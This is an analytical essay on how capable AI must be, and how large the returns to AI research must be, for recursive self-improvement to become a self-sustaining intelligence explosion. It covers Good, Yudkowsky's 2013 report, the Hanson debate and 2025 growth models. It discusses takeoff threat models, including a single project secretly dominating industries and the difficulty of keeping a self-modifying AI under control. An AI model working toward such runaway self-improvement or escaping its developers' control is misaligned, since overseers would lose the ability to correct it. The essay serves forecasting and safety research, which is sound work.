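# The minimal conditions needed to start an intelligence explosion

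## How clever must the machine be? From Good in 1965 to Yudkowsky in 2013

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence. AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it further, and progress speeds up with no extra human effort. The process depends on recursive self-improvement, which here means any feedback from what AI systems can do to the making of better AI systems. That feedback can be weak: AI systems already improve the code that trains their successors, and this counts as recursive self-improvement even if progress would quickly stall without human researchers. An explosion requires feedback that sustains itself, and people have wondered since the 1940s how capable a machine must be before that happens.

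The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar question in his 1949 lectures on automata that build other automata. The blogger lukeprog reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). It describes a "critical size" of complexity below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, each machine can build something more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive".

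Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, applied the thought to intelligence. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once engineers had a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million, they could set it to designing a better one. He did not say what "good enough" meant. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need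 ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no need to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good also replied to this, arguing that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He gave no grounds for the factor of two, but it is a guess about how much extra intelligence a given extra effort produces, and most of the later dispute is about that quantity.

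In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) judged Good's condition sufficient but far more than necessary. Good's machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A program that was superb at computer science and hopeless at charming people would still set off the same cycle of machines designing better machines. Yudkowsky worried that Good's extravagant premise had distracted readers from much weaker ones that would probably be enough.

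### The chain reaction

A machine that can design a better machine may not be sufficient to start an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

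Yudkowsky explains the threshold with a nuclear pile. In a heap of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Here *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. For AI, *k* can stand for how much further improvement each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is one half, an improvement worth one unit leads to another worth a half, then a quarter, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to two units, so feedback only doubles the value of the first improvement. If *k* is above one, each round is larger than the last, and nothing inside the process stops it.

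The first nuclear pile, in Chicago in December 1942, shows how little separates the two cases. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. After each earlier pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, *k* was 1.0006 and the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The reaction's speed depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come late, from the further decay of fission products. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946. If the remaining "prompt" neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the counterpart of a late neutron is a gain that has to wait for a new chip factory. Prompt gains are those a system can use almost at once, from better code or rented computers. Yudkowsky forecasts a process with *k* well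 above one on prompt gains alone, often nicknamed "FOOM" or a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky says that the pile illustrates the question and proves nothing about AI. It also fits the word "explosion" imperfectly, because a constant *k* above one gives ordinary exponential growth, as in a savings account. He notes that the world economy already behaves as if its *k* were slightly above one. For the percentage growth rate to rise, the gains must also raise *k* or shorten each round. In his simplest example of shorter rounds, he takes the old rule that computing speed doubles every 18 months and supposes that the researchers themselves run on the computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He does not believe that number, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than raw speed, but he does think progress would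 accelerate.

There is also a mathematical argument for the opposite case, which he calls the intelligence fizzle. In many search problems, an exponential increase in computing power produces only a linear gain in performance. If an AI puts work *w* into improving itself and gets back log(*w*), then reinvesting gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the sequence settles almost immediately. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908 and the second 6.915.

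Yudkowsky responds with the fossil record. If brains had become exponentially harder to improve, each stage of human evolution should have taken far longer than the last. Instead, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change from *erectus* to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million. Selection may have acted much more strongly on brains in the later period, however, which could have produced harder improvements in a similar time. Yudkowsky grants part of this objection, but replies that a mutation with a tiny advantage usually dies out, so the benefit of each successful change cannot have shrunk very far. The fossil record makes steeply diminishing returns to brain improvement less plausible, but it reflects the reproductive success of apes and does not settle the value of *k* for a machine doing computer science.

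### Between evolution and the engineers

Yudkowsky starts from natural selection, the one process that has already produced a human-level mind. It works through random mutation, the reshuffling of genes and the unequal survival of the results. It has no foresight or model of the world, and it could not write a paper on computer science. So, in principle, a process needs very little sophistication to arrive at a design for a human-level intelligence.

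Evolution needed an immense amount of trial and error. Yudkowsky uses Eric Baum's estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms lived and died before humans appeared. Each improvement also spread slowly. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population, and doing so takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. For a 3% advantage among 100,000 animals, that is a 6% chance and 768 generations. By contrast, a programmer can build a mechanism with hundreds of interlocking parts in a day.

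Even Baum's range may be much too low. Intelligent observers find themselves only on planets where intelligence evolved, so no one observes the planets where it didn't. Yudkowsky accepts that the true amount of search could therefore be almost arbitrarily larger. He adds that any such hidden difficulty probably lies early in evolution, because mouse-like ancestors evolved into humans in about fifty million years, which is rather short for a step so improbable that it never happens on most planets.

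Human engineers, by contrast, try very few designs and choose them with care. In particular capacities they have beaten natural selection in far less time. Wheeled vehicles outrun cheetahs, for example, and the Saturn V rocket outflies falcons. By 2013 engineers had worked on AI for about sixty years without starting an intelligence explosion. Programs that imitate evolution hadn't started one either. They could design a decent radio antenna, and some ran perhaps a hundred times more efficiently than the naive version, but they had far too little computing power to produce anything close to a spider's brain.

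Yudkowsky proposes that the explosion could start with an AI whose design ability falls between that of natural selection and that of a human computer scientist. Such an AI might make worse design decisions than the computer scientist but many more of them, and it might try far fewer designs than natural selection did but choose them better. It could also use each gain immediately in its next search, which evolution could not do. Nobody used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. An AI only slightly cleverer than natural selection might therefore need to build only one successor significantly better than itself, which would then take over the design work.

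This argument gives good reason to think the gap is open, but no evidence that anything in it would start an intelligence explosion. The two known failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because evolution never had the chance to reinvest and the engineers had not finished.

To turn the picture into a forecast, Yudkowsky imagines a frontier on a graph of a designer's intelligence against the amount of search it carries out. A new system crosses the frontier when no earlier process was at least as intelligent and searched at least as much. Researchers push this frontier outward all the time, and no crossing so far has started an intelligence explosion.

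Here Yudkowsky appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After *n* trials without a success, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which rises with *m*. After fifty crossings without a success, for example, the fifty-first would have about a 2% chance, and the next fifty together would have about a 50% chance. Yudkowsky does not give these numbers. He concludes only that the probability is much less than 50% for the next crossing and much higher for some crossing within the coming decades.

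Yudkowsky rightly presents the rule as a way to reason consistently from ignorance, but its predictions are less reliable than the formula suggests. Nobody has defined what counts as one crossing, so *n* could be ten or ten thousand. The rule treats all crossings alike, although later ones involve more capable systems and should be more likely to succeed. It also assumes at the start that every success rate between zero and one is equally likely, which all but excludes a rate of exactly zero. Given enough trials, the rule will therefore predict an explosion even if one is impossible.

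### The compiler, the mice and von Neumann

The lowest case in his range is the optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own source code, but repeating the process gains nothing more because the faster compiler applies the same rules. This is recursive self-improvement with a *k* of about zero after the first round.

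Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that any AI less capable than a competent computer scientist would, like the compiler, contribute almost nothing to its own progress. He suggests that mice would do hardly better than chance at modifying mice. If so, human researchers would have to keep improving the AI until it could do computer science about as well as people, which puts the threshold close to human level in at least that field. The AI's general intelligence could still be lower, since a machine with roughly the overall intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be unusually good at programming.

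At the top of the range, he imagines the AI equivalent of von Neumann, running fast and in many parallel copies, and exploring computer science more deeply and widely than any human designers have. Such a machine would make more and better improvements than people could. If it could not build something better than itself, people could not do so either. So if an explosion is possible at all, it should have begun by this point, and probably well before.

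Yudkowsky's median guess is that starting an intelligence explosion takes much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than the fast parallel von Neumann. This whole range falls short of Good's ultraintelligence. He reasons mostly that the range is wide and the answer is unlikely to lie right at either end.

The upper bound is the most solid part of the argument, but it holds only if an intelligence explosion can happen at all, which depends on *k*. The range between the lower and upper bounds is wide. AI systems that improve training code are well past the compiler, but the bounds don't establish how far these systems still have to go.

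Yudkowsky expected the transition to be abrupt. He thought a self-improving system would either stall without outside help, as every AI had by 2013, or start improving rapidly. Only a narrow range of systems in between would make slow, steady progress on their own. This follows if greater ability strongly increases the rate of improvement. If the effect is weak, the range could be wide, and a society could spend a long time with such systems.

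### How much hardware, and how much self-modification

A threshold of ability doesn't specify how much computing power the machine would need to compete with all the people working on the same problem. One intimidating estimate multiplies seven billion people by a hundred billion neurons each, a thousand synapses per neuron and a hundred firings per second, to get roughly 10^26 operations per second. Yudkowsky thinks this figure is a very poor measure of what civilisation can apply to a research problem.

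Most people are not scientists, and most scientists do not work on AI. Those who do must sleep, sit in meetings and spend decades in education. They share ideas through speech, so each listener has to rebuild the thought from scratch, whereas a trained AI can be copied. If seven thousand people worldwide worked on the relevant problems, that alone would cut 10^26 to 10^20, before accounting for these other limits. A brain can also apply only part of its power to an unnatural task. Programs running on fewer than three billion operations per second matched Garry Kasparov's strength at chess, and a pocket calculator beats anyone at multiplication.

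Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky first took this as proof of how poorly human minds combine. He then learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, and noted that this substantially weakens the evidence.

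Yudkowsky concludes that a moderately well-funded project may easily be able to buy as much computing power as civilisation effectively applies to these problems. This conclusion is tentative because he lists the discounts without multiplying them out. The count also covers only thinking and leaves out the computing power that experiments consume. He considers an objection in the style of the economist Robin Hanson, that humanity cannot spend all its time on research because it has to feed itself, and AIs would presumably have to support themselves too. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could do routine paid work with a small part of its hardware. The pay would fall if many AIs competed for that work, but he argues that one AI would be well ahead of the others. The hardware argument therefore depends on this further claim, which Hanson disputes.

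Yudkowsky defines self-modification broadly. It includes an AI that rewrites its own code, writes a successor, designs a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers, as long as the total problem-solving ability in the system goes up. He rejects stricter definitions, such as one on which an isolated program improves itself only if its shortest possible description gets longer. It is easy to prove that such improvement must be slow, but the proof has no bearing on whether a machine can invent powerful technology.

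The minimum is higher for a project that wants to stay in control of its AI. Such a project may require the AI to prove that each change to itself preserves its goals before making it, so the AI has to understand itself rather well. While a careless project can let its AI tinker as soon as the tinkering helps, a careful one must wait until the AI is good enough at computer science to check its own work, except for changes that the designers can show to be harmless. Yudkowsky calls this delay a significant handicap, even for a team with better hardware or smarter researchers. His median guess is for a careless project.

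### One machine or a whole economy

All of this assumes that a single machine is the right unit to ask about. Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008, thought it was not. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, which opens with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, put the tools through repeated rounds of improvement, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

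Hanson was thinking of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and it seemed as well placed as any to become an UberTool. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argues that a few key insights are never enough, because a tool becomes effective through thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Good ideas also leak, and competitors copy them. If AI develops this way, growth will come from an economy that shares improvements, and no single project will get far ahead of the rest.

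Yudkowsky's short answer in the debate was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. Engelbart's mouse, by contrast, did not improve his brain. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs should accumulate a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

The 2013 report explains more fully that although knowledge leads to more knowledge, the leading country has not left all the others behind because knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. Hominids did leave chimpanzees behind, because no useful gene passed from one to the other. The outcome for AI therefore depends on whether projects resemble countries or species. One project can pull ahead if designs differ so much that systems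 can't use each other's improvements, or if the leaders keep their methods secret. If the designs converge and projects trade improvements freely, the whole population of AIs grows together.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the single project, mainly because he expected the returns to be very large. In his deliberately absurd example, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after it is discovered, so a second project is very unlikely to find it in time. But he acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share source code, and that this had moved him "significantly" towards thinking Hanson's picture possible.

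Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree less about the size of the minimum than their debate suggests. If AI projects share their improvements, *k* can exceed one for the AI economy as a whole while staying below one for every project in it. If Hanson's objection is right, the condition for starting an explosion would apply to a population of AIs doing research rather than to a single clever machine. It would depend on how many there are, how good they are, and how freely their results circulate. Engelbart is decent evidence for that view, though he is only one case, and his tools did not invent anything themselves.

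Neither Good nor Yudkowsky could propose a measurement that would settle the matter. Yudkowsky's summary of the report calls the minimal conditions "the great open uncertainty". The report has no unit for intelligence or for the amount of search, so nobody can plot a given AI system on the frontier, and its upper bound is a thought experiment about a mathematician. The report's closing list of open questions includes how likely an explosion is to begin with an AI less intelligent than a human. Yudkowsky writes that he does not see how anyone could find out, but also sees no strong reason why people must remain ignorant. He instead asked each side to write down its curve of returns, the improvement in AI that a given amount of research effort produces, so that others could check it against history.

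## What returns must AI research yield? The threshold proposed by 2025

By 2025 much of the debate had moved from how intelligent the first machine must be to how much its research would yield. Suppose AI systems double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This larger workforce then works on the next doubling, which is harder because the easier ideas have already been found. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less time than the last, and slows down if it takes more. Yudkowsky had asked both sides to write down a curve of returns. The relationship between research effort and software efficiency is such a curve, and its threshold, where each doubling takes as long as the last, can be compared with data.

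Most of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data drive the acceleration while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Holding the stock fixed makes an explosion harder to achieve, since companies would in practice keep buying chips. It also leaves out building factories, the slowest part of the process.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying equation in 1995. Economic growth had stayed roughly steady over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, and older models, in which more researchers meant faster growth, struggled to explain this. Jones let ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Applied to AI software, his equation is:

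dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures how much parallel effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), so if β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

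While humans do the research, L depends on hiring. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, software eventually improves at λ/β times that rate. This ratio, r, is called the returns to software research. It is also roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so people can try to estimate r from the history of human research, before AI does any of it.

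If AI does all the research, labour becomes the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so L = C × A, where C is the compute available for running them. The growth rate becomes δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With C fixed, the growth rate rises as software (A) improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, and the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The total time stays below about 41 months, however many doublings there are. This is singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held forever. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5, and the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months.

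Even when r is below 1, software keeps improving, which is a much milder outcome than Yudkowsky's fizzle, where the gains nearly stopped after one round. An r of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, as a *k* just above one did for the neutron count in Fermi's pile. The condition r > 1 is therefore stricter than a *k* just above one.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. A lambda of 0.4 and a beta of 0.2 also give an r of 2, yet the first three doublings then take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the singularity arrives after about 93 months instead of 41.

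### Epoch's estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure r for several kinds of software. All three worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They measured output using published estimates of how fast each field's programs had become more efficient. They used the OpenAlex research database to count the people who had published papers on the subject, and took that count as the input.

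In four of the fields, they had only one number for output, the average rate of improvement over the whole period. One number cannot determine both lambda and beta, so they used Bayesian inference. They started from a broad prior, which gave r a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that one observation.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% range |
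|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below it, and that estimate has the weakest basis. Erdil and his co-authors derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

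The data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, were much better. They included 255 measurements of its progress and daily counts of the tests that its developers ran. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value of 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given 2.4, about three times the estimate. That shortcut works when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, which they hadn't here.

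Uncomfortably, the only field with a central estimate below 1 is also the one with the best data. But Stockfish is only one program, and counting tests comes closer to measuring computing than human labour.

The same method gives an r of about 0.25 for productivity in the whole US economy. But even with 66 years of data, Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that their measure of research had no effect on productivity. They warn that their estimates for software are tentative, because they can't check whether an equation fits when they have only one observation.

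### The case for r above 1

Eth and Davidson (2025) made the fullest argument that these numbers could support an explosion, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They put most weight on computer vision, which relies on deep learning, as language models do. They add that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch suggested an r at least as high for language models. They also roughly estimate an r of 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. The same shortcut failed for Stockfish, and they advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

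Epoch's vision data measure how much compute it takes to train a system, but the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Developers can also use more efficient training to build a more capable model. To count such gains, Eth and Davidson say that software has "doubled" when an improvement adds as much to research as doubling the number of AI systems would.

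This definition lets them raise the estimate. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, might multiply r by up to two, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r becomes roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while compute for experiments was growing, which it would not do in a software intelligence explosion.

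They think r is probably above 1 under present conditions, but they are much less sure about its value once hardware is fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, given full automation and no deliberate slowdown, between 30% and 60%. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The upward adjustments are guesses about quantities that nobody has measured well, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above 1.

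### Weak data and a stretched equation

Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho, who co-wrote Epoch's estimates, have since argued that both the data and the equation are too poor to settle the question. Counting papers on language models misses work that began in other fields. Residual connections, for example, are standard in language models, but the idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting staff and compute at AI companies leaves out the academics whose ideas those companies use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. The data on output are no better, since a single average rate can't show whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

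They also object to the equation. Jones wrote it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times over within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also treats a cleverer AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies of a weaker one, but even unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, might contribute very little.

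Compute takes up roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and Whitfill and Ho use that share to measure how much research output depends on compute. On that basis, r falls to about a third of its measured value if compute for experiments stays fixed, which would put all their central estimates below 1. This result depends on how far labour can substitute for compute, which is itself disputed.

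Whitfill and Ho propose experiments to address this. Researchers could retrain models with old and new methods and data to see how much of the progress came from better data. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Others could test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a fixed stock of chips would matter less. Whitfill and Ho admit that the last test may need a training run at the scale of the largest models, which few organisations can afford. Still, random budgets would separate the effect of compute from that of labour, which is hard to do with historical data because both rose together.

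### Starting from full automation

The substitution L = C × A works only if AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson therefore start from full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every task in AI research and development without humans.

The AI workforce would be very large from the first day, because training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. Each copy might do less work than a human expert. If an early system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But further efficiency gains would narrow that gap.

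Eth and Davidson suggest that the new labour might cut the doubling time for efficiency from about six months to one or two. This speed-up happens whatever r is. In one of their examples, the first doubling of software, counting new capabilities too, takes a month and r is only 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. With an r of 3, the later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. To tell whether an explosion had begun, one would therefore have to see whether the doublings were getting shorter, since a year of very rapid progress could happen either way.

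Full automation is enough to start an intelligence explosion if r is above 1 and nothing else blocks the loop, but the derivation doesn't show that it is necessary. An AI that does most of the research also adds to L, and Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up well before AI replaces all human researchers. Assuming full automation keeps the algebra simple, because human labour doesn't multiply when software improves, but it places the starting point towards the von Neumann end of Yudkowsky's range. The 2025 threshold is the minimum return needed once a machine can do the whole job, so it doesn't establish whether a less capable machine would be enough, or how much less capable it could be.

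### When each new model takes months to train

The largest models take months to train, so doublings can't shrink to a few days if every improvement has to wait for a new model. Eth and Davidson point out that some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around an existing model, don't need a long training run. For the rest, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they can cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

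If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Davidson estimated that retraining would stretch the time between full automation and strongly superhuman AI by a factor of one to three, so it would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

The arithmetic is correct, but this answer makes the condition for an explosion harder to meet. Gains that a developer uses to shorten training runs can't also be used to make the AI better at research, so r must stay above 1 while runs get shorter. Eth and Davidson concede that this may be impossible. The calculation also assumes that runs can keep shrinking towards zero.

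### How much progress, and what ends it

Davidson and Houlden simulated the whole process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) Their version of full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed. The model then draws random values for four quantities:

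- **The initial speed-up.** Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model mostly suggested that software progress would become 10 to 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- **The returns, r.** The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The benefit of parallel labour.** Doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of progress between 0.15 and 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3. This affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.
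- **The distance to the limits of software.** The range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Davidson and Houlden's median for r starts from Epoch's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 to account for improved capabilities and raise it to 4 for gains after training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each larger scale of hardware opens up. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for software moving closer to its limits by 2030. Every step is a judgement, and the result is sensitive to each one. Without the adjustment for gains after training, r would be about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

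The process ends when software reaches its limits. No software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist, so at some point a fixed set of chips can do no better. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researchers take 10^28 operations to train, against about 10^24 for a human brain from birth to adulthood. Matching the brain would improve training efficiency by about four orders of magnitude, though it could be anywhere from two to six. They add another four to ten for ways of beating the brain, such as better teaching material and learning rules that biology can't use, and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In their model, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating once r drops below 1, long before improvement ends. If r starts at 1.2, this happens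 after a sixth of the doublings.

The simulations give a 57% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at the recent overall rate, in one year. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The chance of at least ten years' progress in one year is 18%. Davidson and Houlden advise rounding these probabilities to 60% and 20%. Including retraining barely changes them. In a version where AI gradually takes over the research, the chance of at least ten years' progress rises to 32%, partly because that version starts further from the limits and with a higher r.

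If r were exactly 1 and nothing limited progress, there would be no explosion, but these one-year figures would be almost the same. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years of software progress. A steady sixfold speed-up would deliver that in a year, and the assumed range gives a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large. Ten years of overall progress would take a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance.

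The returns matter much more over shorter periods. The model gives a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, compared with about 21% if the speed stayed constant. It gives a 12% chance of ten years' progress in the same time, which would take a sixtyfold speed-up. The assumed range of initial speed-ups doesn't go that high, so the whole 12% comes from runs in which progress accelerates.

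## What else must hold? Compute, remaining human tasks, hardware and cycle time, 2025 to 2026

The condition r > 1 comes from a simple model of research in which AI researchers need no computing power beyond what they run on, hardware never improves, every gain is available at once, and humans have nothing left to do. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 each drop one of these assumptions. Most of the resulting conditions are harder to meet than r > 1, but letting hardware improve makes an explosion easier.

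### Can labour replace experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers doubles every few months while the supply of chips stays the same, they may have to queue for chips to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and adding more of only one doesn't increase output.

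Whitfill and Wu put both inputs into the growth equation. With chips fixed, they get three different conditions for an explosion:

| Elasticity | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1, as before |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research > 1 |
| Below 1 | Improvements get easier to find as software advances (β below zero) |

If the elasticity is below 1, compute limits research effort however much labour is added. An explosion would then require software to become easier to improve as it advanced, and in that case a fixed team of humans could produce one without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

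They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, so the growth in compute per employee shows how readily companies substituted compute for employees. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would leave r > 1 as the only condition.

But this calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. As the largest models grow, experiments near their scale need more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

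The answers differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while experiments became more expensive. Companies were shifting their research spending from wages to compute. Since compute was the cheaper input, this suggests that it could replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

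Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when it changes. The higher estimate also drops to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently. And adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

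Tom Davidson had already answered an earlier form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch had pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing. If labour and compute carry equal weight, that value caps software progress at about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there are. The full range of economists' estimates implies caps between 2 and 100 times the present speed. Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible, because a vast research staff could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

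Davidson also doubts that experiments have to be near-frontier. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, unless researchers were scarcer than chips for most of the decade.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Any value below 1 fails Whitfill and Wu's condition because growth must eventually slow, but progress could first reach up to about 32 times today's speed at an elasticity of 0.83, or about 1,000 times at 0.91. Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. Compute could still slow one noticeably. By his formula, a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress 10 times at an elasticity of 0.83, compared with 32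 times at an elasticity of 1. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

### When hardware and the economy join in

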